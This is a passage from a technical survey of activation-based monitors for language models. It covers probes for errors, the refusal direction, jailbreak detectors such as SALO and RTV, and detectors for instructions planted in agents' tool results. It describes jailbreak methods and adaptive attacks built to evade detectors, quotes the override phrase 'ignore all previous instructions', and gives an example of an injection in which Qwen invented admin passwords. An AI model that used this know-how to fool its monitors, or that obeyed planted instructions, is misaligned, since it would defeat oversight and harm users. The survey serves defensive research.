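The timing of the signal depended on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, the score started high and fell in Llama, rose towards the end in Qwen, and varied with the mixture in Falcon. A monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning would get the weakest signal from Qwen.

A monitor is also less useful if training has taught the model to evade it. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that probes kept high recall after the reasoning text had stopped revealing hacks.

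### Mistakes without manipulation

Models also make ordinary mistakes, and a detector of manipulation should not flag them. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied simple memory errors in 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The model answered with a single token and wrote no reasoning. *Legible Failures* tested whether a linear probe could identify the correct action word from the activations at the question's final token.

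On questions that a model got wrong, the probe predicted the right word 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words in the list. This average covers 14 of the 16 models, because the other two made too few mistakes. The rates ranged from below chance to 65%. The researchers also kept the list fixed and changed only which noun the question was about. The probe predicted the matching word about half of the time, averaged over all 16 models. A probe that detected only which words were present would have been right 12.5% of the time, so on most models the probe was using at least some of the pairings. Whenever the model's answer differed from the probe's, the researchers added a vector that pushed the model from its own answer towards the probe's, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models.

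The activations can therefore indicate the right answer while the model gives a wrong one, even when nobody has interfered with the model. A monitor that looks for conflict between a model's internal state and its output, as some of the honesty probes described earlier do, would have to account for this.

The probe added less as a detector of mistakes. Ravulapalli and colleagues used the probe's confidence as a score, making it positive when the probe agreed with the model's answer and negative when it disagreed. This score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 in AUROC, but it beat the entropy of the model's output probabilities by only 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.078. On six models, a probe fitted once kept an average lead of 0.10 over the model's confidence when the words, the filler or the amount of filler changed. The experiments had no text baseline, and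 a few lines of code could have extracted every answer directly from the prompt.

Larger shifts in the data can remove the probe's advantage altogether. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), two open models wrote programs and then judged whether each was correct, answering yes or no in one token without reasoning. Running the programs on tests showed whether each verdict was right. A linear probe predicted this from the activations at the last token before the verdict. The baseline was the probability the model gave to its own verdict, not a separate reader's judgment of the code. The table gives AUROCs for competition problems (LiveCodeBench), practical tasks that use software libraries (BigCodeBench), and competition problems in Python, C++ and Java.

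| Trained on → tested on | Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | Qwen3-Coder-30B, confidence | gpt-oss-20b, probe | gpt-oss-20b, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition → competition | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Competition → practical | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Practical → practical | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Practical → competition | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Same programming language | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
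| New programming language | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The probe performed close to chance on a new kind of problem for both models. Its performance dropped less on a new programming language. Campos and colleagues also tried a probe restricted to six directions they had found to control the verdict. In a new language, this probe did better than the original for Qwen3-Coder, scoring 0.73, but not for gpt-oss. For Qwen3-Coder, it fell below chance when moved from competition problems to practical tasks.

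Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but largely because they detected hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on activations from before the model wrote any code had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as a probe on activations from after the whole program. The early probe scored 0.51 at ranking different programs for the same problem, no better than guessing. The activations of gpt-oss contained more information about individual programs. Its later probe scored 0.77 at ranking programs for the same problem, but only 0.61 in a new programming language.

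Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their trajectory classifiers detected mathematical errors almost as accurately after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end. They suggest that unstable reasoning can be detected almost at once, but a classifier that had learned which questions are hard would produce the same result. Their probes that did not use trajectories were much weaker on mathematics than on harm, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on one set of problems and 0.31 to 0.76 on another.

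### Probes and text monitors on nine tasks

Ivanova and colleagues compared probes with text methods on nine tasks about the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and the replies of Gemma 3 27B. Seven of the tasks were yes-or-no questions. The probes were linear probes, probes on sparse autoencoder features, and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. The text methods were GPT-5.2, with or without a few labelled examples, and TF-IDF, a simple classifier that counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts.

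Their main score multiplies recall by the share of normal cases that the detector does not flag. Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The example detector in the first section, with 60% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, would score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Probes had their clearest advantage in predicting whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 when trained on other subjects and tested on mathematics puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, partly because it predicted that Qwen would stop after almost every passage. Linear and autoencoder probes also scored highest at predicting whether Gemma would use a command to delete itself after being told repeatedly that its answer was wrong. But GPT-5.2 had a similar AUROC on this task when it gave a confidence score, so the probes' advantage came mostly from better thresholds.

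On the two tasks about outside influence, the results depended on the data. In one, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. This answer was always correct, so methods could not detect the influence by checking for mistakes. GPT-5.2 did best on familiar material, scoring 0.77 against 0.60 to 0.66 for the probes. On a second test, with only 20 questions about everyday physical tasks, the attention probe did best with 0.67, while GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46 and TF-IDF to 0.40.

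In the other task, the user gave an opinion on a moral dilemma, and the detector had to tell whether the model agreed only because of that opinion. A linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.83, but both fell to about chance when the task changed to judging whether comments were sarcastic. TF-IDF's score fell the least. Much of the drop occurred because thresholds did not carry over to the new task. The labels also overlap with uncertainty, since an unsure model is easier to sway. A baseline using only the model's uncertainty about its answer at points throughout the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83.

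The best probe or TF-IDF classifier beat the best version of GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. This count overstates the evidence for activations, because TF-IDF reads only text. The trained methods also had far more labelled data, with about 46,000 examples for the task on when reasoning stops, while GPT-5.2 had at most a handful. GPT-5.2 did better than most probes at telling whether a chain of thought was longer or shorter than usual for its prompt, perhaps because it could estimate what a normal one would look like.

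The task closest to detecting manipulation was telling whether an answer was unusual for the model. Ivanova and colleagues ran Qwen at least 200 times on each question, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept questions on which the less common answer appeared in 10% to 33% of runs. Each method then classified single runs by whether they gave the common or the rare answer, with the two groups matched for length. GPT-5.2 did better than the probes on familiar questions, but on new ones most methods barely beat chance. Ivanova and colleagues could not tell whether the methods were too weak or whether a single run contains too little information about what the model usually answers.

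An operator can get that information by running the prompt many times, as the researchers did to make the labels, but this takes far more compute than a probe. A rare answer also does not prove manipulation, because every rare answer in this test came from ordinary random sampling.

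## Jailbreak experiments: what happens to the refusal direction

Some jailbreaks work by suppressing a model's activity along its refusal direction. Harmless prompts also produce low activity along this direction, so low activity alone can't identify an attack. Detectors that use activations from several layers or tokens can separate many jailbreaks from harmless prompts, but their published tests omit important cases.

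### Finding and testing the direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues calculated a candidate direction for every layer and for each token in the part of the chat template that follows the user's request. They tried the candidates on a second set of prompts and kept the one that worked best at stopping refusals when erased and causing them when added, with little effect on other behavior. To erase the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

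x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. They did this at every layer and token, but in the opposite test they added the difference of means at only one layer.

Erasing the refusal direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, led them to answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused. Adding the direction led them to refuse harmless requests. Both tests are causal because they measure how behavior changes when the activations are altered.

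The direction did not control refusal completely. With the direction edited out of its weights, Llama-2 7B answered harmfully to 80% of requests in another test set when run without a system prompt, but to only 23% when run with its default system prompt.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak on Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one in three forms: unchanged, with a random string at the end, and with an adversarial suffix (a string that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusal). In the first two forms, the activations at the last token of the prompt aligned strongly with the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, they aligned with it only about as much as they did for harmless requests. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This part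 of the study covered one model and one suffix.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The refusal direction is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues left open whether it represents refusal, harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted or refused it. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing tokens, grouped by whether the model refused.

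Zhao and colleagues tested the difference causally by adding a question to harmless requests that asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same under refusal steering, because "No" can also express refusal. A reader raised a similar point about their forum post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words that express refusal.

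Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. A classifier that used the harmfulness signal identified 75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, identified 17.8%. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal at the end of the request in most of the models it tested. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. One jailbreak succeeded on Qwen 14B 97% of the time but reduced the signal less.

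Refusal also involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, and all the directions they sampled from these cones controlled refusal. A cone here is the set of directions formed by adding positive amounts of a few basis vectors.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of prompt, including questions with missing information and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them still increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. Erasing the safety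 direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the other kinds of prompt. A detector that projects onto one direction therefore measures only part of what happens when a model refuses.

### Why a low refusal score is ambiguous

The table gives invented scores on a refusal direction, read at two places for each of three prompts. The key word is "healthy" in the first prompt and "poison" in the other two.

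| Prompt | Last token, late layer | Just after the key word, middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for tips on staying healthy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plain request for a way to poison a neighbour | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The same request with an adversarial suffix | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At the last token, the jailbreak looks exactly like the health question. No threshold on that score can catch one without the other.

The earlier score separates them. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so a suffix cannot change earlier activations, and the two poison requests must have the same score just after "poison". A threshold of 0.5 at that point flags both. To flag the jailbreak but not the plain request, a detector could subtract the last-token score from the earlier one, which gives 0.8 for the jailbreak and 0 and 0.1 for the other two prompts.

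Real jailbreaks follow several patterns. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt in a late layer. DAN gives the model a persona without restrictions, PAIR uses another language model to keep rewording the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task.

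| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |

All the jailbreak prompts in this comparison had succeeded, so PAIR's result shows that a jailbreak can work without lowering the refusal score. CodeAttack is harder to detect because both its scores were close to those of harmless prompts.

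Activations from the model's reply can help detect such attacks. Once the reply had begun, DAN and PAIR produced activations similar to those of ordinary harmful replies, and CodeAttack's activations moved away from those of harmless replies. But Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of prompt at the reply token where its signal peaked, which a monitor would not know in advance. By then the model has also started to write the harmful text, which a text classifier could check.

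### SALO: reading the tokens before the suffix

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, built a detector called SALO that looks for signs of refusal throughout the prompt. To find where refusal begins, they first copied activations from a run on "How to make a bomb?" into a run on "How to make a cake?", three layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused to discuss cake. Across 40 such pairs of prompts, copying worked best at the harmful word and just after it, where the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. In a test of 160 pairs on Llama-3.2-3B, copying from the token after the harmful word caused refusals more than 60% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 30% for the last token.

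SALO takes the raw activations of every token in 11 layers near the middle of the model. It slides small filters over this grid of layers and tokens, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and keeps the highest value each filter produces anywhere in the prompt. A linear classifier turns these values into a score.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on about 5,500 prompts from two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-Chat, after removing prompts marked as jailbreaks and those longer than 400 tokens. They set the threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate on XSTest, whose harmless prompts mostly resemble harmful ones, and used the same threshold for every attack. They expect far fewer false positives in ordinary use but did not measure this.

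The table shows recall at that threshold alongside the recall of a linear probe. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it, the GCG algorithm optimises suffixes, and AutoDAN searches for fluent jailbreak prompts.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, SALO | Qwen2.5-7B, probe | Mistral-7B, SALO | Mistral-7B, probe | Llama-3.1-8B, SALO | Llama-3.1-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
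| Prefilling | 99% | 97% | 99% | 68% | 99% | 87% |
| GCG | 88% | 83% | 97% | 71% | 85% | 64% |
| AutoDAN | 99% | 99% | 99% | 32% | 100% | 99% |

SALO was much better than the probe on Mistral, and better on GCG for all three models. It was not consistently better at telling safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, where its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 and the probe's was 0.93 to 0.97. A detector that projects the last token onto a difference-of-means direction caught 0.4% of GCG prompts on Llama and none on Qwen. It also caught only 13% and 50% of plain harmful requests on the two models, so suppression is not the only reason it failed.

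These recall figures count every attempted attack, including those the model refused. On Llama, 88% of GCG attempts failed without a detector. SALO missed 15% of the attempts, which could in principle include all of the 12% that succeeded.

The experiment also doesn't show that activations are needed. A filter that rejects improbable text caught every GCG prompt on all three models, although it caught hardly any plain harmful requests and between 0% and 67% of AutoDAN prompts. Hu and colleagues did not train a text classifier on SALO's 5,500 prompts. Such a classifier might do especially well on prefilling, because that attack leaves the harmful request visible. The argument from backward-looking attention covers only text added after the request, so the test results are the only evidence that SALO works on other jailbreaks.

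In their own adaptive test, Hu and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen both to produce a harmful answer and to lower SALO's score. Over 70 prompts, SALO's recall fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. Harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7%, and only one prompt both evaded SALO and drew an answer that counted as harmful. It was a request for a review of a product the writer had never used. Another suffix evaded SALO but disrupted the request so badly that Qwen answered a question about manipulating financial markets by discussing a programming tool. They conclude that an attacker cannot remove the signal without removing the harmful meaning. That conclusion is too strong for a test with 50 optimisation steps and a single setting that put heavy weight on evasion. A setting that balanced the two goals better might have found more successful attacks.

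SALO also depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful. Hu and colleagues warn that SALO may miss requests written in Base64, a text encoding, or in a cipher that the model fails to decode. They have not tested it on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### The rebuilt JBShield detector

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, first broke JBShield, an earlier detector. JBShield flagged a prompt only if its last token scored high on both a "toxic" direction and a "jailbreak" direction, each read at one layer, so an attacker needed to lower only one score. Its designers had reported that no adaptive GCG attack succeeded. Derya and Sunar optimised suffixes on Llama-3-8B to weaken refusal and lower the toxic score. In the best configuration, 53% of the suffixes they generated both evaded JBShield and produced a harmful answer.

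Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers per prompt. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, it learns the normal range of these numbers for each group and how they vary together. A prompt's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the closer group. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, and unlike SALO it treats a plain harmful request as normal, on the assumption that the model will refuse it.

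On new prompts, at a 5% false-positive rate, RTV caught all 164 suffix attacks designed to beat JBShield. At a 1% rate, it caught 81%. Its AUROC was 0.995. The researchers then tried 50 prompts from each of nine standard attacks, without adjusting RTV. The original JBShield had an advantage in this comparison because it was calibrated on 30 examples of each attack and needed the attack type to be specified in advance.

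| Attack | RTV recall | JBShield recall |
|---|---|---|
| SAA, DrAttack, Puzzler, Zulu translation, Base64 | 100% each | 97% to 100% |
| IJP (jailbreaks collected online) | 96% | 91% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | 58% | 77% |
| Suffixes designed to beat JBShield | 100% | about 0% |

RTV did worst on fluent text. Derya and Sunar attribute this to PAIR prompts producing activations close to those of harmless prompts. RTV's perfect recall on Zulu and Base64 may simply be because such text is unusual. A harmless question in Zulu might be an outlier too, but their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

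The reported false-positive rates were 7% on harmless prompts and 3% on plain harmful ones. The researchers chose the threshold that gave a combined rate of 5% on these same prompts. The figures therefore don't show what the false-positive rate would be if the threshold were set in advance and applied to new prompts, even ordinary ones.

Using several layers helped less than the detector's design might suggest. One layer with five tokens caught 98% of the suffix attacks designed to beat JBShield, while three layers with only the last token caught 93%. Relying on one layer still has a theoretical weakness. Mitra (2026) points out in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that a defence comparing one layer with harmless activations cannot detect an attack that matches them there. A November 2026 revision withdrew the paper's experimental results because of code errors, but this argument does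 not depend on them. It also applies to RTV if an attacker can match all 15 numbers.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV against two attacks designed with full knowledge of it. The stronger attack evaded RTV and drew a harmful answer on 7% of prompts, using about 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that these two goals conflict, because weakening refusal moves the activations away from the harmless pattern needed to evade RTV.

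The formula for these attacks casts doubt on the result. The term meant to move a prompt towards the harmless group is a constant divided by the squared distance from that group. The attack minimises this term, which would push the prompt farther away. In a pilot test of five weights for the term, the smallest worked best, which would be expected if the term were hindering the attack. If the code matches the formula, the 7% figure is poor evidence of how well an attacker who optimises for evasion correctly would do.

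Derya and Sunar acknowledge that they tested only one model, that other models would need a different choice of layers, and that RTV would need recalibration if users' prompts changed over time.

### Information a model holds but does not act on

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and causally used if changing it changes what the model does. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving Qwen2.5-7B two-option multiple-choice questions, once with an instruction to answer and once with an instruction to withhold the answer and refuse. When the model was told to refuse, a linear probe still recovered the right option perfectly, although the model never gave it.

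Copying the last token's activation from the answering run into the refusing run made the model answer every time. Copying it from the refusing run into the answering run never produced a refusal. When three tokens' activations were copied in that direction instead of one, the model refused 84% of the time and never gave the answer.

When the instruction was to give the wrong option instead of refusing, copying a single token worked in both directions, so the difficulty of restoring instructions does not fully explain the earlier result.

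Adding or removing the average difference between refusing and answering runs also did not reliably control refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a small amount of it at one layer stopped all the answers, but it took four times as much to make the model refuse 84% of the time. In Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, adding or removing the difference had almost no effect even though it was still concentrated in one direction, which shows that a direction can clearly separate two behaviors without controlling either.

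Liu and colleagues got these results mainly on an artificial task. They also tested harmful prompts, using only examples that passed strict selection, and found a similar but less uniform pattern.

A detector can use a signal that does not influence the model's response. SALO benefits from this, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. But such a signal is evidence about the request rather than the model's response, so a monitor that relies on it will also flag attacks that the model was about to refuse.

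## Experiments with instructions planted in documents and tool results

A planted instruction need not ask for anything harmful. "Forward this email to Anna" is an ordinary request when the user makes it and an attack when it appears inside an email the user wants summarised, so a detector of harmful content can easily miss it. The email contains the instruction whether or not the model recognises that the user never asked for it, and the instruction controls the model only if the model forwards the email. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on the same attacks and found that some were better at detecting attacks that worked and others at detecting attacks that failed.

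### Activation deltas

An early approach was to measure how much a document changes the model's activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, did this in four steps:

1. Put the user's task into a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and record the activation at the last token.
2. Do the same with the task followed by the document.
3. Subtract the first activation from the second. The difference is the activation delta.
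4. Classify the delta with logistic regression, trained on documents with and without a planted task.

The subtraction removes part of what is specific to the user's task. In terms of the matched filter described earlier, the first reading provides part of the expected activation, but it doesn't include the change that a harmless document would cause.

The training data consisted of encyclopedia paragraphs, half of them with an ordinary question or task inserted. The test data contained malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks, none of which had appeared in training. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, a probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.994 to 0.999. Classifiers that read only the text did nearly as well on the same test, with Meta's Prompt Guard scoring 0.974 and Microsoft's Prompt Shields 0.988, compared with 0.996 for deltas from Phi-3 14B. On a harder private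 collection, the deltas scored 0.934 and the proprietary text classifier 0.959. After the researchers retrained their probe on similar data, it scored 0.989.

When harmless documents contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, phrased as part of the text ("you may be wondering..."), the probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.99 in later layers, so it was not simply reacting to questions. In early layers, the AUROC was about 0.6.

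Real conversations were harder for the detector. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise chats between people and ChatGPT, which contain many instructions that nobody planted. They used a second version of the detector, a small network that measures the distance between the two readings. The average distance was 0.55 for clean documents, 1.57 for poisoned ones and 1.15 for the chats. The chat average fell to 0.54 only when the prompt emphatically told the model to ignore any instructions in the chat. The researchers take this drop as a sign that deltas track the instructions a model is likely to follow. But distances were about the same whether or not the model had carried out the planted task, so deltas seem to measure mainly whether an instruction is present.

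These scores come from models released in 2023 and 2024, each reading a document supplied with a single request. Research has since moved to agents, which work in many steps and call tools such as an email search or a bank transfer. The main probes in the newer studies classify one activation instead of the difference between two (the delta), and Gupta and Tembey did not include deltas in their comparison.

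### Exposure probes

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes to detect whether an agent has just read a planted instruction. The experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, a messaging service and a travel agency. Each point where the agent is about to act is one case, labelled positive if the latest tool result contains an attack, whether or not the agent then obeys it. The probe reads the activation at the end of the marker that opens the agent's turn, before the agent has written anything.

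The eight open models had between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on simulated applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from the probes' training data. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the reported layer by its score on this same test. Model size made little difference, and the probe for the smallest model had the highest score.

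The signal does not depend on the agent's own state. A probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well on transcripts from other models as those models' own probes did. This agrees with Gao's limit, since a planted instruction is in the text and any model that reads the text could find it. It also suggests that a small open model could screen documents for a closed model.

A model can contain this signal and still act unsafely. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read a planted instruction and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model's written reasoning identified the risk, but the model took a non-defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never discussed the risk. Non-defensive actions include more than obeying the attacker, so 47.0% is not an attack success rate. Gupta and Tembey cite these figures as evidence that a model can register an attack without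 resisting it. They also cite a comparison of labels on the same model, in which probes for exposure scored 0.959 to 0.976 on new data and probes for attack success scored 0.825 to 0.891.

Dong and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a defence. Whenever its score passed 0.5, they started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions, and did the same for the next three turns. This cut the success rate of difficult attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the protection came from the warning itself, since giving it at every turn cut the success rate on Qwen3-8B to 3.6%. The probe's benefit was on attack-free tasks, of which Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% when the probe decided when to warn, compared with 54.3% when the warning was constant and 65.6% with no defence.

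### What the exposure probes respond to

High scores on AgentDojo can come from the structure of the data. In Dong and colleagues' data, the negative cases are other moments in attacked runs, so they differ from the positive cases in timing and in how much text the agent has just read. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) repeated the procedure on six open models and added a baseline that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the activations or the words. Testing on new applications does not expose this shortcut, because planted instructions arrive at similar moments in all of them.

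They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task with nothing planted. In applications the probes were trained on, the median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, so the probes detected something about the attack itself. But at the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack and 90% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

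Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced the first two rates to 17% and 11%, and the rate for harmless instructions to 33%. A word-counting classifier trained on the same cases distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did, but was worse at detecting attacks that lacked the usual formatting.

The false alarms on look-alikes fit another result from Dong and colleagues. They asked each model to choose between opposing statements about its situation, then ranked 128 explanations by how well the answers matched the probe's scores and predicted exposure. "Prompt-injection risk is present" did not rank first for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the top explanation was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, and many harmless documents also contain such directives.

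### Which token to read

A probe's performance can depend as much on when it reads the activations during an agent's turn as on the choice of model. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate hijacked runs from "aligned" ones in AgentDojo's simulated bank. They compared reading the activations when the tool result enters the model with reading them later, when the model commits to calling a tool. The table gives recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

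| Model | At the tool call | At the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67% | 99% |

Zhu and colleagues tested a detector that measures similarity to a single direction from aligned to hijacked runs. On Llama, this detector did worse at the earlier point, with 37% recall at the tool result compared with 70% at the tool call.

The labels refer to hijacking, but the probes may have detected the presence of an attack instead. Llama-3-8B obeyed the planted instruction in every attacked run, so its aligned runs must have been the ones without an attack. A probe could separate the two groups by recognising the planted text, and that signal would plausibly be clearest just after the text arrives. Dong and colleagues, whose labels are explicitly about exposure, likewise found that the signal weakened once the agent had written its tool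 call.

### Five signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security vendor Operant AI, tested five signals on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Every prompt had a trusted task and a block of external content. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls in the same template for each model. In one successful attack, the task was to summarise a support ticket about travel expenses, but the ticket contained an instruction to list administrator login pages instead. Qwen made up plausible addresses and default passwords.

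A GPT-5.6 model judged twice, separately, whether each reply had materially followed the attacker's instruction, with a further review where the two judgments disagreed or were unsure. Quoting or refusing the instruction did not count as following it. By this standard, 800 of the 2,000 attacks on Qwen succeeded, as did 569 of the 2,000 on Gemma. None of the detectors had access to these outcomes in training.

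The five signals come from different parts of the model's processing:

- **PIShield**, which Wei Zou and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt at one layer. Its training data are pairs of prompts with and without a planted instruction.
- **Attention Tracker**, by Hung and colleagues (2025), uses attention heads that normally attend to the user's task but shift away from it during an attack. Gupta and Tembey selected 19 such heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma, using 30 normal sentences and 30 that began "Ignore previous instruction".
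- **The role probe** is trained as described in the section on tampering. Here it measures how strongly the external text resembles a system message in the model's activations.
- **The exposure probe** is the one by Dong and colleagues, trained on AgentDojo runs and then applied to these single prompts.
- **The Jacobian lens**, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), converts activations into words. A classifier then uses the appearance of words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" to score the prompt.

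Attention Tracker's score is simple to calculate. For each selected head, let A(task) be the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the user's task, and A(content) the attention it gives to the external content:

focus = A(task) / (A(task) + A(content))

The score is 1 minus the average focus. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the task and 0.1 to the content has a focus of 0.75 and contributes 0.25 to the average score. If an attack reverses the two amounts, the head contributes 0.75.

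The Jacobian lens refines the logit lens from the section on injection by first estimating what the remaining layers would do to an activation. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change, here of each number in the final activation with respect to each number in the earlier one:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts and includes effects on the current and later tokens. Multiplying an activation by J gives an approximate final activation, which the model's usual last step converts into token probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues describe a case in which the lens showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had registered search results as a prompt injection, although it didn't mention this in its reply. The version in this comparison also uses the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it can't stop a response before the model starts writing it.

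The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating successful or failed attacks from the harmless controls.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
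| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones in both models, while PIShield and the Jacobian lens detected failed attacks better. An overall score doesn't show this difference. On Qwen, Attention Tracker scored 0.794 and PIShield 0.793 across all 2,000 attacks.

Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise a blatant attack and therefore reject it, whereas a subtler one may leave a weaker trace of recognition but affect the answer more. One of the failed attacks on Qwen told the model to "ignore all previous instructions" in the middle of meeting notes. A model has to use information from the external content to obey a planted instruction, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that. Role probes have a similar link to behaviour. In earlier tests by Ye and colleagues,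 planted instructions succeeded 2% of the time when the text's activations least resembled those of a user's message, and 70% of the time when they most resembled them.

The results could have other explanations. Successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, length and source, and the comparison had no text baseline. To get more successes, the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, which ended with a sentence telling the model to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request. That sentence might attract attention or resemble a system message. However, the same pattern appeared on Qwen, where the stronger versions made up only 7% of successful attacks, compared with 41% on Gemma, so they are unlikely to explain all of the pattern.

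The table also does not rank the original methods, because Gupta and Tembey adapted them to a common format. They moved the exposure probe from agent runs to single prompts, and they had the role probe measure resemblance to a system message instead of the usual resemblance to a user's message. The exposure probe was trained to detect the presence of a planted instruction but did better on attacks that took control of the model, which is a reason not to judge a detector by its training label.

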